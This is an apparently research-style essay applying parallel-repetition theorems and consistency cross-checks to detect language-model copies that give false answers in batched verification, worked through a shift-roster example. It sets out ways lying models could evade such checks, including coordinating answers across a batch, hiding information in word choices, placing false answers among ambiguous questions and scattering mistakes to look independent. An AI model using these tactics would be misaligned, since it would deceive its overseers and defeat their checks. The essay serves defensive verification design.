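When two rounds are played together, each prover can answer each round with its question bit from the other round. Each prover then has the same two bits in both rounds, with question and answer swapped. The rule depends only on whether each prover's pair contains a 1, so both rounds have the same result. The provers pass both with probability 2/3, instead of the 4/9 expected if the rounds were independent. No-signaling strategies, which can coordinate hidden answers in ways that separated provers can't, do no better in this game.

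As in Feige's game, the rule leaves the provers some freedom. If both receive 0, either may supply the 1. In the swapping strategy, a bit from another round determines which of them does.

### The same trick with batched questions

Feige's game can be written as questions for an AI system. For each check, the verifier independently draws two shift reports, half of all reports being from shifts with a senior nurse on duty, and gives one to each of two copies of a model. Each copy has to pick one of the two reports and state whether a senior nurse was on duty for that shift. The verifier accepts if both copies pick the same report and are right. A copy that reads its reports for all the checks in one context can base its answer to the second check on its report from the first.

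Nobody would use this exact test, since even honest copies would fail half the time. But many ordinary questions contain a similar choice. A verifier might ask for the most serious violation in a set of records, or for one passage that supports a conclusion. The copies then help decide which fact the verifier checks, and therefore which of them has to guess. Batching lets them use the other questions to decide.

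The roster test has both features. The rule copy can choose which entry to change when it repairs a broken rule, and each copy can read all its own questions before answering. Even so, a strategy as good as Feige's may not exist for the roster.

The values of these games are proven, but we can apply them to language models only by analogy. In the theorems, the liars agree in advance which bit each will use. Two copies of a model could in principle arrive at the same plan because they have the same weights, but the theorems give no probability of that. The flips that Xie and Alanwar measured show that one item can affect a model's answer to another, which Feige's strategy requires. They don't show that the effects are coordinated between contexts.

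### Why the length of answers matters

Holenstein's bound for two batched contexts divides the number of tests by log<sub>2</sub>(|A||B|), the number of bits in a pair of answers. The bound falls more slowly when answers are longer, because a longer answer can contain more information about the other questions in the batch.

This term comes from one step of the proof. Suppose liars pass a certain m of the n rounds with probability p, and let ℓ stand for log<sub>2</sub>(|A||B|). Holenstein shows that they pass at least one of the remaining rounds, given that they passed those m, with probability at most

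v + 15√((mℓ + log<sub>2</sub>(1/p))/(n − m))

In the proof's imaginary batch, the two liars, Alice and Bob, must invent the same questions and answers for the m passed rounds. But in the real batch, those answers could depend on every question, including the one that only Alice or only Bob has seen. The m pairs of answers can contain at most mℓ bits of information about the remaining questions. This limit is useful only if mℓ is small compared with the number of remaining rounds.

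With v = 0.9, the argument guarantees one hard round for about every 300,000ℓ rounds in the batch, or one in about 775,000 for the roster test, where ℓ is 2.58. Doubling the length of the answers halves the number of hard rounds the proof guarantees. Braverman and Garg face a similar obstacle. Their proof hides the answers of one round among those of T others, and the information this reveals grows in proportion to T log s/n, where s is the number of possible pairs of answers.

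The dependence on answer length is real, not just a weakness of these proofs. In *Error reduction by parallel repetition*, Feige and Verbitsky (1996) proved that no fixed number of parallel rounds is enough to reduce the soundness error of every two-prover test from one constant to another. In Holenstein's statement of their result, for infinitely many values of s there is a game with a value of at most 3/4 whose value is still at least 1/8 after log s/log log s rounds, up to a constant factor. If the rounds were independent, a 3/4 chance of passing each one would mean a chance below 1/8 of passing all of them after eight rounds, whatever the length of the answers.

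### A game in which each answer describes the whole batch

*Forbidden Subgraph Bounds for Parallel Repetition and the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem* (Hązła, Holenstein and Rao, 2016) applies Feige and Verbitsky's construction to three or more provers, in a version that makes it easy to see what the long answers do.

Take three provers and a batch of n rounds. In each round, the verifier picks one prover at random to be special, sends it a 1, and sends the other two a 0. A sequence of special provers, one for each round, counts as balanced if each prover is special in exactly n/3 rounds. Every answer consists of a set of round numbers and one additional round number. The verifier accepts a round if the answers meet three conditions:

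1. Each number from 1 to n appears in exactly one of the three sets. The sets then describe a sequence, in which a prover is special in the rounds that its set contains.
2. All three provers give the same additional number, and it belongs to the set of the prover who is special in this round.
3. The sequence that the sets describe is balanced.

A prover who sees the whole batch knows in which rounds it is special. In every round, it reports the set of those rounds and gives the current round's number as its additional number. The three sets then describe the verifier's real choices, so the first two conditions always hold. The third holds exactly when the real sequence is balanced. This is the same for every round, so the provers pass all n rounds or fail all of them.

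For a batch of 30, the real sequence is balanced with probability 2.7%. Provers who see only one round's question pass that round with probability at most 2/3. If they could do no better in each of 30 independent rounds, they would pass them all less than once in 190,000 attempts. In larger batches, their chance under the joint strategy falls roughly as 0.83/n, far slower than exponentially. The verifier can also allow unbalanced sequences. With the largest suitable lists that Hązła and colleagues cite, the chance falls more slowly than any fixed power of 1/n.

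The limit of 2/3 holds because a prover in a single round has only two prepared answers, one for a 0 and one for a 1. To pass every time, the three provers would have to describe a balanced sequence whichever of them is special. Some block of rounds would have to belong to the first prover in one case, the second in another and the third in the last, while all other rounds stayed the same. But moving a block from one prover to another changes how many rounds each has, so the three sequences can't all be balanced. The provers therefore fail for at least one of the three equally likely choices of special prover.

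The strategy needs long answers because each answer must describe the prover's full list of questions. The set takes n bits and the additional number takes about log<sub>2</sub> n, so a batch of 30 needs about 35 bits per answer. A verifier building such a game for a larger batch would have to allow longer answers.

According to Hązła and colleagues, Feige and Verbitsky's result also limits how much Raz's bound for two provers can improve. If a bound depends only on the value of a single test and the number of possible answers, s, better proofs can reduce the penalty for long answers by at most a factor of about log log s.

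Long answers help liars less with some sets of questions. If the verifier draws the provers' questions independently, for example, the liars' chance of success falls exponentially at a rate that depends only on the questions, so longer answers can't make the decline arbitrarily slow. Hązła and colleagues proved the same for several simple patterns of related questions. They left open whether this holds for every set of two-prover questions, but it does not hold for the three-prover questions above.

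### The cost of free text

Language models often answer in sentences. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can hold log<sub>2</sub> 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. Two answers of 100 tokens each can hold about 3,300 bits, compared with 2.6 bits in the roster test. Holenstein's formula therefore requires about 1,300 times as many checks. With v = 0.9, the number needed for a 1% bound rises from about 71 million to about 92 billion.

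This count includes every possible string of tokens, most of which are gibberish. A verifier could reject those, but even sensible prose allows many word choices, which liars could use as a code.

No verifier could run 92 billion checks, so the general bound gives no practical guarantee for free text. Better proofs may lower this number, but in the worst case many checks are unavoidable. For 3,300 bits, log s/log log s is about 280. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, liars can still pass some games with answers of about this length at least one time in eight after a few hundred rounds.

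### What the verifier compares

A long answer helps a liar only if its contents affect whether the verifier accepts. Suppose both copies write 100 tokens, but the verifier reduces each answer to "yes" or "no" and compares only those. The rest of the text can't affect the result, so the theory can treat each answer as a single bit.

Parnafes, Raz and Wigderson, in *Direct product results and the GCD problem*, made this idea precise for general acceptance rules. They improved Raz's bound using the rule's communication complexity, the number of bits that two people, each holding one of the answers, must exchange to tell whether the verifier accepts.

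Holenstein describes a version of his formula in which the logarithm of the partition number replaces log<sub>2</sub>(|A||B|). For a given pair of questions, a block is a set of first answers and a set of second answers such that the verifier accepts every combination. The partition number is the smallest number of non-overlapping blocks that contain all the accepted answer pairs, for whichever pair of questions needs the most blocks.

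The roster test needs only two blocks, one for answers in which both copies report "yes" for the shared shift and one for answers in which both report "no". The partition number is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the formula now requires about 28 million tests instead of 71 million. The projection bound is still much lower, at about 6,640 tests.

The partition number is at most the number of answers available to either prover, because the verifier can form one block for each of that prover's answers. If one prover may answer only "yes" or "no", two blocks are enough, however long the other prover's answer is. If the verifier sorts each answer into one of k categories and then compares the categories by any rule, k blocks are enough.

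The table gives the number of tests needed for a 1% bound, assuming v = 0.9 in every case.

| What the verifier compares | Blocks needed, at most | Logarithm (bits) | Tests for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no verdict from each answer | 2 | 1 | about 28 million |
| One of eight categories from each answer | 8 | 3 | about 83 million |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 100, accepted if within 5 of each other | 101 | 6.7 | about 184 million |
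| The full text of two 100-token answers | 10<sup>500</sup> | 1,661 | about 46 billion |

The last row covers a verifier who asks whether two explanations contradict each other and lets any detail affect the decision. If the verifier still compares the full texts but requires them to match word for word, the test is a projection game, and 6,640 tests are again enough. But a judgement about consistency usually allows many acceptable second answers for each first answer, so the projection bound doesn't apply.

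Another of Holenstein's theorems gives a bound that doesn't depend on the length of answers. If no-signaling provers pass a single test with probability at most w, they pass n parallel tests with probability at most (1 − (1 − w)<sup>2</sup>/6400)<sup>n</sup>. Ordinary separated provers can do no better, so the bound applies to them too. With w = 0.9, about 2.9 million tests bring the bound down to 1%, even when the answers are free text. For the roster test, however, w is 1, so the theorem gives no protection.

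Comparing less of each answer can also make a single test easier to pass. Suppose the verifier compares only verdicts instead of full texts. The logarithm in the formula falls from 1,661 to 1. But if the liars' best chance of passing a single test rises from 0.9 to 0.99, because the verifier now misses contradictions in the details, that rise alone multiplies the required number of tests by 1,000. Together, the two changes reduce the total only from about 46 billion tests to about 28 billion. The total falls by the full factor of 1,661 only if comparing verdicts exposes the false claim as often as comparing full texts did.

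## Designing the questions in a batch

A verifier that keeps using batches to reduce how much it reads can still choose which questions go into them. A liar passes in a shared context because it can make up new entries for every batch. The verifier can limit this by comparing some answers with those from another context, or by making it harder for each copy to know what the other has to answer.

### Re-asking one item

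The design that requires the least extra work adds one short question. The verifier puts q questions in one context and applies its usual checks to the answers. It then picks one of the q questions at random, asks it again in a fresh context, and rejects if the two answers differ.

Guan and colleagues prove a bound for this design as part of their work on rewinding. Suppose a liar that always gave the same answer to the same question would pass the usual checks with probability at most ε. A liar that sees all q questions together then passes the checks and the re-asked question with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)/q. The proof is short:

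1. The fresh copy sees only one question, so it answers from a fixed table.
2. Let b be the probability that at least one answer in the batch differs from this table. If none differs, the usual checks see only the table's answers. The liar therefore passes without any difference with probability at most ε, and also at most 1 − b.
3. If at least one answer differs, the verifier re-asks such an item with probability at least 1/q. The liar therefore passes with a difference with probability at most b(1 − 1/q).
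4. The sum of these two limits is largest when b = 1 − ε, which gives the bound.

The roster test, with its bound of 0.9, is the case q = 3 and ε = 0.7.

With q = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 95%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 91 independent repetitions, each with a new context for the batch and another for the re-asked question. But if the verifier asked all twenty questions in fresh contexts, every answer would come from the table, and the bound would be 1% after twenty contexts.

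The verifier can also re-ask r of the q items, each in its own fresh context. The same proof then gives 1 − (1 − ε)r/q. The table uses q = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| Items re-asked per batch | Bound for one batch | Batches needed for 1% | Fresh contexts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 91 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 17 | 85 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 7 | 70 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1 | 20 |

Re-asking a single item is therefore an inefficient way to settle one claim. It makes more sense when the verifier needs the answers to many batches anyway, because it adds only one question to each batch, and a system that keeps giving false answers will probably fail a check eventually.

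Re-asking a single item is no more effective in a longer batch. Suppose one context reports 300 entries, three for each of 100 rules. The fresh copy's roster breaks at least 30 of these rules on average, and the batch has to change at least one entry in each broken rule. On average, at least 30 of the 300 entries therefore differ, so the re-asked entry differs with probability at least 0.1, the same guarantee as with one rule.

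The verifier must pick the item at random, because a liar that could predict the choice would answer that item from its table and change the others. If a question depends on earlier turns, the fresh copy needs those turns too. Honest models sometimes change their answers between contexts, so a single mismatch doesn't prove a lie.

### Overlapping batches

The verifier can compare more answers at once by giving two contexts overlapping batches. For the roster, it picks ten shifts at random for both contexts and ten more for each context separately. It shuffles both lists, gives both contexts the same instructions, and rejects if their answers differ on any of the ten shared shifts.

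A copy's strategy is now a table with a row for every possible list of twenty shifts. Copies that answer from one roster always pass. It would be useful to know that copies must be answering from one roster if they nearly always pass. Complexity theorists call a table that follows a single rule a direct product, and the comparison a direct product test. *New Direct-Product Testers and 2-Query PCPs* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, 2009) credits Oded Goldreich and Shmuel Safra with pioneering these tests.

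Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Direct Product Testing*, proved that near-perfect agreement implies a fixed rule. If the lists share half their items and the copies pass with probability above 1 − ε, one fixed rule gives every answer in all but a fraction O(ε) of the batches, meaning at most ε times some constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The result also holds for unordered batches that contain up to half of all the items.

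In the proof, the verifier compares one more shared item at a time. The pass rate can't fall noticeably with every extra comparison, so at some point another one makes almost no difference. Agreement on the items already compared then almost determines the answer to the next item, whatever else is in the batch. This gives a partial roster for each set of compared items, and these partial rosters can be merged into one. According to *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (2017), taking the majority answer to each item across all batches gives a good candidate for the fixed rule.

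Shuffling matters because a model's answer can depend on an item's slot. If a shared shift always appeared in the same slot in both lists, copies could pass by using a different roster for each slot. With shuffled lists, the theorem gives a single roster for all slots.

A larger overlap also makes errors easier to catch. Suppose a copy answers from one roster but flips one randomly chosen entry in every batch of twenty, so every batch contains an error. Two such batches pass about 90% of the time if they share one shift, because the flipped entries are usually outside the overlap, but only about 28% of the time if they share ten. For an overlap of t items in batches of k, Dinur and Steurer's theorem limits the average number of answers per batch that depart from the rule to O(εk/t).

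To rule out a mismatch rate of 5% or more, the verifier needs 90 pairs of batches that all agree. If the rate were that high, the chance of all 90 agreeing would be below 1%. The number of pairs needed doesn't depend on the size of the roster. But each pair needs its own two contexts, and the copies answer 3,600 questions in total, more than the 3,000 entries in this roster.

### When agreement does not imply one rule

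The guarantee no longer holds at lower pass rates. Suppose liars prepare two random rosters and use each for half of all possible batches. They pass about half the time, although neither roster accounts for more than about half the batches.

In a more elaborate plan, the liars rank all 3,000 shifts in advance and prepare a separate random roster for each. Each copy then answers its batch from the roster for the highest-ranked shift in that batch. Two overlapping batches contain thirty different shifts, and the highest-ranked of these is one of the ten shared shifts with probability 1/3. When it is, both copies use the same roster and pass. Yet each roster determines the answers in at most 20/3,000, or about 0.7%, of batches.

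Impagliazzo and colleagues add a third context to deal with low pass rates. For lists of 100 shifts, the test works as follows:

1. The verifier gives lists A and B ten shifts in common.
2. It gives lists B and C the other ninety shifts of B in common.
3. It accepts if the answers agree on both overlaps.

The ranking plan almost always fails this test. List B shares its highest-ranked shift with A or C but not both, so the copies use different rosters for at least one comparison.

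The theorem covers pass rates that are exponentially small in a power of k when each list has k items and A and B overlap in about √k of them. If the pass rate is ε, a fixed rule matches a fraction of at least ε/4 of the batches on nearly all their items. With only two contexts and the same overlap, no such conclusion is possible for pass rates below 1/k. Even with three contexts, the liars may follow the rule in some batches and coordinate their answers in others.

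Agreement on random shifts also doesn't show that the roster obeys the rules. A random list of twenty shifts contains a given rule's three shifts with probability about one in four million. Even with 10,000 rules, only about 0.25% of lists contain a complete rule. Liars can answer from a broken roster almost everywhere and change entries only in those rare lists. This is consistent with Dinur and Steurer's theorem, because its fixed answering rule may fail in a small share of batches. To check the rules, a verifier must therefore draw batches that regularly contain all three of a rule's shifts.

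### Asking for a whole answer and a piece of it

The roster test gives a whole rule to one copy and a piece of it to the other. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) call this kind of step oracularization in *MIP\* = RE*. A verifier can use it to turn any two-prover game into a projection game.

Suppose a verifier asks one copy who was in charge at the end of a night shift and another who took over in the morning. A judge then decides whether the two accounts are compatible. Each account may have many acceptable partners, so this isn't a projection game. The oracularized version uses a pair copy and a single copy:

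1. The verifier sends both questions to the pair copy, and the judge checks its two answers for compatibility.
2. It picks one of the two questions at random and sends it to the single copy.
3. It rejects if the single copy's answer differs from the pair copy's answer to that question.

If the original game has value v, the new game has value at most 1 − (1 − v)/2. The single copy's table contains an answer to every question, so it is a strategy for the original game, and the proof for the roster test applies with two answers instead of three.

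With v = 0.9, oracularization raises the limit for a single test to 0.95. In fully separate contexts, the verifier would then need 90 tests instead of 44 for a 1% bound. With two batched contexts, however, oracularization can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For a judge who compares the full text of two 100-token answers, Holenstein's general bound requires about 46 billion tests, while the projection bound for a game with value 0.95 requires about 28,000.

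One drawback is that the answers must match exactly. An honest model that writes 100 tokens of prose twice will rarely produce the same words, so the verifier has to ask for something with a fixed form, such as the name of the nurse in charge. The pair copy also has to answer two questions per test.

The verifier can also check consistency by sometimes asking both copies the same question. Ji and colleagues give an example that also works for rules of the form "exactly one of these two shifts has a senior nurse". The verifier picks a random rule and independently chooses which of its two shifts to send to each copy. The answers must match if both copies get the same shift and differ if they get different ones.

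Neither copy knows which condition applies. If some roster satisfies at least 90% of the rules, honest copies can pass at least 95% of the time. If no roster satisfies more than 60%, dishonest copies pass at most 90% of the time. These bounds hold when every shift appears in the same number of rules.

### Neutral and confusing questions

In the ordinary roster test, a copy that receives a rule about shifts 14, 802 and 2,311 can infer that the other copy has been asked about one of them. Anchoring makes this less certain because the verifier randomly replaces some questions with neutral ones that require no real answer. Each question has a fixed chance of being replaced, independently for each copy. If either copy gets a neutral question, that test passes automatically.

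In proofs about batches, there is a step where two liars facing a single test have to invent the same imaginary batch. Neutral questions help with this step because a neutral question to one copy can be paired with any question to the other, which gives the liars a common starting point.

If the verifier replaces a quarter of the questions, both copies get real questions in 9/16 of the tests. This raises the value of the roster test from 0.9 to 1 − (9/16) × 0.1, or about 0.944. A 1% bound then takes 80 tests instead of 44, even in fully separate contexts.

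Anchoring helps mainly in harder settings, since an exponential bound already holds for two provers without quantum resources. Mohammad Bavarian, Thomas Vidick and Henry Yuen introduced anchoring in 2015 and proved that the liars' chance of passing an anchored game falls exponentially with repetition for any number of provers, including provers that share quantum entanglement. Nobody has proved this for every unmodified game with three or more provers. Ji and colleagues anchor their games before repeating them in parallel, and so does *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (Bowen, Chapman and Vidick, 2025).

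Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had earlier used extra questions to confuse the provers. Impagliazzo and colleagues analyse a version of their test for rules that each involve two items. With 100 rules, it works as follows:

1. The verifier picks ten shifts at random and sends them to the shift copy.
2. For each of these shifts, it picks a random rule that contains it.
3. It adds ninety random rules and sends all 100, shuffled, to the rule copy, which reports both entries for each rule.
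4. It accepts if the copies agree on the ten shifts and the rule copy's entries obey at least 90% of the ninety extra rules.

Suppose the liars' roster breaks 30% of the rules. To reach 90% compliance, the rule copy has to repair about two thirds of the broken ones. It can't tell the extra rules from the ten that matter for the comparison, so it will also repair about two of those ten. Each repair changes one of the rule's two entries, and half the time the shift copy also reports that entry, so the copies disagree about one shift on average.

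In general, let δ be the smallest share of the rules that any roster breaks, and let k be the number of rules in the batch, about √k of which contain shared shifts. Liars then pass with probability at most e<sup>−δ√k/c</sup> for some constant c, provided this bound is below 1/4. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the answers. Honest copies whose roster obeys every rule always pass.

But the design uses most of its questions for confusion. Impagliazzo and colleagues acknowledge that Rao's bound for ordinary repetition is better, because its exponent grows with δ<sup>2</sup>k, which is larger than the design's δ√k once δ√k is above 1. They see no reason why a better analysis of the confusing questions couldn't give an exponent of δk, which would beat both.

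### Fortification

Liars who pass some tests in a batch can be more likely to pass the rest, because the remaining questions are then more likely to come from a set on which their strategy works well. Dana Moshkovitz's method of fortification, introduced in 2014, changes a game so that no large set of questions is much easier than the whole. Formally, every subgame that restricts each prover to a subset of its questions, and still contains at least a fraction δ of the question pairs by probability, has a value of at most v + ε. The verifier hides each real question in a list, has the prover answer the whole list, and checks only the answers to the real questions. *Parallel repetition via fortification* (Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen, 2018) extended the method to all two-prover games and to games with more provers. A fortified game repeated n times has a value close to v<sup>n</sup>, with an error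 that depends on ε, δ and the number of possible answers to an original question.

The lists can be extremely long. Bavarian and colleagues require the lists to mix the questions well, as measured by a number λ that must be at most (ε/2)√(δ/2). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that limit is about 0.0018. With 3,000 shifts, only lists of about 2,970 or more entries can meet it, so the shift copy would have to write out nearly the whole roster for each test. With millions of shifts, the lists would still need roughly 300,000 entries.

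### Drawing every question pair afresh

All these designs depend on random choices, and a verifier might try to save effort by generating a whole batch from a few random bits. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 rules and each shift appears in ten of them. There are 30,000 possible pairs of a rule and one of its shifts, so choosing one pair takes about 15 random bits. Choosing fifty pairs independently takes about 744. A verifier could instead use 17 bits to choose one of 131,072 prepared batches of fifty tests.

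Liars who know the prepared batches can take advantage of this:

1. Each copy guesses which question the other received in the first test. The rule copy is right with probability 1/3 and the shift copy with probability 1/10, so both are right with probability 1/30.
2. If they are right, both know the first pair. If first pairs are evenly spread, only four or five of the prepared batches begin with it.
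3. Those batches contain about 220 rules. A made-up roster can almost certainly obey so few rules, and the liars have prepared one for each possible first pair. Both copies answer from it and pass every test.

The liars therefore have at least about a 3.3% chance of passing, compared with 0.5% for fifty independent tests in separate contexts. Adding tests to each prepared batch won't reduce this chance as long as one roster can still satisfy all the rules in the remaining batches.

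Feige and Kilian proved a general version, which Moshkovitz, Ramnarayan and Yuen restate in *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition* (2016). It applies to a game with N question pairs if each question to one prover has at most d possible partners and liars can pass with certainty on any set of N<sup>a</sup> question pairs, for some fixed a above 0. If the verifier uses at most c log N random bits for the whole batch, the liars' chance of passing is at least (2d)<sup>−4c²/a²</sup>, however many tests the batch contains.

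This theorem is of little use when each question has many possible partners, because the provers can no longer easily guess each other's questions. Nearly all known proofs show that a single test can be hidden inside a batch, even after the liars have passed some of the other tests, and these proofs also work for fortified games. Moshkovitz and colleagues studied games with many partners per question and showed that no proof with both features can establish that repetition works when the number of possible batches is only slightly larger than the number of question pairs.

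Their result doesn't rule out saving randomness by other methods. Ronen Shaltiel achieved a modest saving for games in which the verifier draws the two provers' questions independently of each other. Irit Dinur and Or Meir achieved a larger saving for games with a special algebraic structure, but lying provers' chance of success falls more slowly with their method than with question pairs that are independent of one another.

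A computer can generate 744 random bits almost instantly, so a verifier that draws its questions by program has little reason to reuse them. The risk is greater when people write the questions by hand and reuse a small collection of batches, because a copy that recognises one question may be able to work out the rest of both lists.

### Comparing the designs

The papers behind these designs prove theorems but do not test them on language models. Guan and colleagues' experiments did not include re-asking. The closest measurements come from Xie and Alanwar, who compared ordinary answers across batches but did not include a cross-check that a lying model would have to pass.

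| Design | Main assumption | Guarantee against liars | Extra questions or answers | Tried on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ask one of q items | Fixed answers pass the usual checks with probability at most ε | Pass with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)/q | One question in a fresh context per batch | Only ordinary answers compared |
| Overlapping batches | Random batches that share half their items | Near-perfect agreement implies one rule for nearly all batches | A second full batch | Only ordinary answers compared |
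| Whole answer and a piece | Honest answers match exactly | Value at most 1 − (1 − v)/2, and the projection bound applies | A third answer per test | Not known |
| Anchoring | Neutral questions replace real ones independently | Exponential fall for any number of provers | 80 separate roster tests instead of 44 | Not known |
| Confusing questions | Rules about two items, with every item in equally many rules | Pass with probability at most e<sup>−δ√k/c</sup> | About k − √k extra rules | Not known |
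| Fortification | Lists that mix the questions well | Close to v<sup>n</sup>, with an added error | A whole list of answers per question | Not known |

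## What a passed batch is evidence for

A passed batch supports a claim only to the extent that a liar would have been likely to fail it. Suppose a verifier thinks a claimed roster has a 50% chance of being valid, honest copies always pass the roster test, and lying copies pass each check with probability 0.9. The table shows the probability that the claim is true after the copies pass all 20 checks in a batch.

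| How the liars' failures fall | Liars pass all 20 | Claim is true, given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 89% |
| Partly together (correlation 0.3) | 55% | 64% |
| All in the same batches | 90% | 53% |

The liars fail one check in ten in every row, so their overall pass rate cannot tell the verifier which row applies.

### Counting correlated checks

The within-batch correlation, ρ, measures how much failures tend to occur together. It is the correlation between the scores of two checks from the same batch, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If each check passes with probability v, two checks from one batch both pass with probability v<sup>2</sup> + ρv(1 − v). Independent checks have ρ = 0. In Feige's game, where the liars' strategy passes both rounds or neither, ρ is 1.

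Correlation makes the share of passes vary more from batch to batch. The variance is v(1 − v)/n for n independent checks, and 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large for correlated ones. A batch therefore measures the pass rate only as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checks would. This quantity is the effective number of checks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. For n = 20 and ρ = 0.3, it gives 20/6.7, or about 3. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, or 3.3 here, however many questions the verifier adds.

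The effective number does not give the chance that every check passes. Three independent checks would all pass 73% of the time, not 55%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) similarly warns that the effective number for a panel of AI judges does not predict how often the majority is right.

The 55% comes from a beta-binomial model. Each batch has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the checks within the batch are independent once that rate is fixed. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses the same model for the errors of several AI systems answering one question. With α = v(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − v)(1/ρ − 1), the chance that all n checks pass is

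α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Here α is 2.1 and β is about 0.233. The first factor is 0.9, and the second rises to 0.93 because a batch that has passed one check probably has a high pass rate. After nineteen passes, the liars pass the twentieth check 98.9% of the time, so passing it gives the verifier almost no new evidence.

Adding new batches reduces the liars' chance of passing much more than making one batch longer. Under this model, the verifier would need about 650 million questions in a single batch to bring that chance below 1%. Eight batches of 20, or 160 questions in total, would be enough if each batch's pass rate is independent of the others. If every question were independent, 44 would be enough.

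### Estimating the correlation from past batches

A verifier with a record of earlier batches can estimate ρ from how much the number of passes varies. Let v̂ be the overall share of passes and S<sup>2</sup> the variance of the number of passes per batch. The estimate is

ρ̂ = (S<sup>2</sup>/(n v̂(1 − v̂)) − 1)/(n − 1)

Suppose ten batches of 20 checks had 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 19, 19, 17, 16 and 9 passes. The overall pass rate is 0.9, so independent checks would give a variance of 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8. The observed variance is 12, which gives ρ̂ = (12/1.8 − 1)/19, or about 0.30.

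One bad batch accounts for most of that estimate. Without it, ρ̂ falls to 0.07 and the effective number of checks rises from 3 to more than 8. Correlated failures are rare and come in clusters, so a short record can easily miss them. If a record contains no failures, the estimate is 0 divided by 0, and the verifier learns nothing about ρ.

The verifier should also assign questions to batches at random. If one batch contains all the hard questions, its failures will look correlated even if the system answered each question independently.

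Even a long record shows only the prover's past behavior. A prover can answer each question separately in a hundred routine batches, then use a joint strategy when it has a false claim to protect. As in Feige's game, switching may not change its overall pass rate. The prover can also make a few scattered mistakes so that the checks look independent. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to trust batches less, but a low one doesn't guarantee that they can be trusted. For a guarantee against every strategy, the verifier needs separate contexts or one of the bounds for repeated games.

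### When honest answers change

Failed checks are also hard to read, because honest models give different answers in different contexts. Suppose a verifier takes a batch of 20 answers, picks five at random, asks those questions again in fresh contexts, and raises an alarm if any answer has changed. If the model falsified two of the 20, and a falsified answer always changes when the model gets the question alone, the five include at least one of them with probability

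1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16) ≈ 0.45

An honest model triggers the same alarm with probability 1 − 0.89<sup>5</sup>, or about 44%, if its batched and single-item answers differ on 11% of items, which is roughly the lowest rate that Xie and Alanwar measured for harm and grading.

A dishonest model's other answers vary too, which raises its total alarm rate to 69%. If the verifier initially put the chance of falsified answers at 10%, an alarm raises it to only about 15%, and no alarm lowers it to about 6%.

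Requiring two changed answers reduces false alarms but misses most of the falsified batches. Pooling the results of many batches works better. A model that falsifies two answers in every 20 changes 19.9% of its re-asked answers, while an honest model changes 11%. The last row of the table treats changes as independent.

| Alarm rule | Honest model | Two of 20 answers falsified |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 changed | 44% | 69% |
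| At least 2 of 5 changed | 10% | 25% |
| More than 60 of 400 changed, over 80 batches | below 1% | above 99% |

The pooled alarm shows that something is wrong with the model's record but doesn't identify which answers are false. About half the changed answers would still be honest. By the time the verifier has enough evidence, the model has given about 160 false answers.

A model that falsifies one answer in 20 is harder to detect, because the gap between the two rates halves and the verifier needs more than 1,200 re-asked answers. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, as in the threshold theorem of Arnon-Friedman and colleagues. If a model gives only one false answer in one batch, there is no pattern to detect.

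The suspect model's own record is a poor source for the honest rate, because the record of a model that always falsifies some answers would give a high baseline. The verifier can instead use questions with known answers, but these must look like the others, or the model can behave differently on them.

Choosing clearer questions helps more than adjusting the threshold. If honest answers changed on 3% of items, the five-question alarm would go off 14% of the time for an honest model and 53% for the dishonest one. About 180 re-asked answers would then separate the two models as well as 400 did before. Asking about each item in many batches and taking the majority helps less. The lowest disagreement Xie and Alanwar found with fifteen batches was 8.4%, and even that would reduce the false-alarm rate only from 44% to about 36%.

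The false alarm rate also depends on what the verifier counts as a change. When the same models predicted star ratings, a new batch changed the exact rating for 16–21% of reviews but rarely moved a rating across the line between three and four stars. A verifier that checks only for ratings crossing that line would have far fewer false alarms, but a dishonest model could turn a four into a five unnoticed. Any tolerance allows undetected lies up to its size, so the verifier should set it smaller than the smallest false statement that would matter.

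Re-asking only the clear questions has a similar drawback, because a lying system can put its false answers among the ambiguous ones. The verifier needs to ask the ambiguous questions in separate contexts from the start, or have a person judge them.

### Falsehoods with no contradiction in them

Perfectly stable answers can still be false. The roster test exposes a lying model only because the rules conflict. Suppose instead that the 3,000 shifts fall into 1,000 separate groups of three, with one rule per group. Then 3<sup>1000</sup> rosters satisfy every rule, and only one of them describes who actually worked. A model that invents any of the others can answer from it in every context and pass every cross-check with probability 1.

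Hidden keys work here because they provide outside information, which is needed to show that a valid roster is the wrong one. A cross-check can only show that no roster obeys the rules. If the model picked one of the valid rosters at random, each entry would match the payroll record with probability 5/9, so eight payroll checks on shifts from different groups would expose the model more than 99% of the time.

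The same limit applies to mistakes. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) had language models verify true and false statements about films and books, and concluded that a model's picture of a subject can be inaccurate yet self-consistent. If both copies in the roster test misread the same abbreviation in the shift reports, they will report the same wrong entries, and the verifier will detect the mistake only if those entries break a rule.

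### Consistency as a measure of forecasts

Researchers have used cross-checks to evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the right answers. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. They checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one, whether the answer stayed the same when a question was reworded, and whether predicted world records never got worse over time. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong.

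| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
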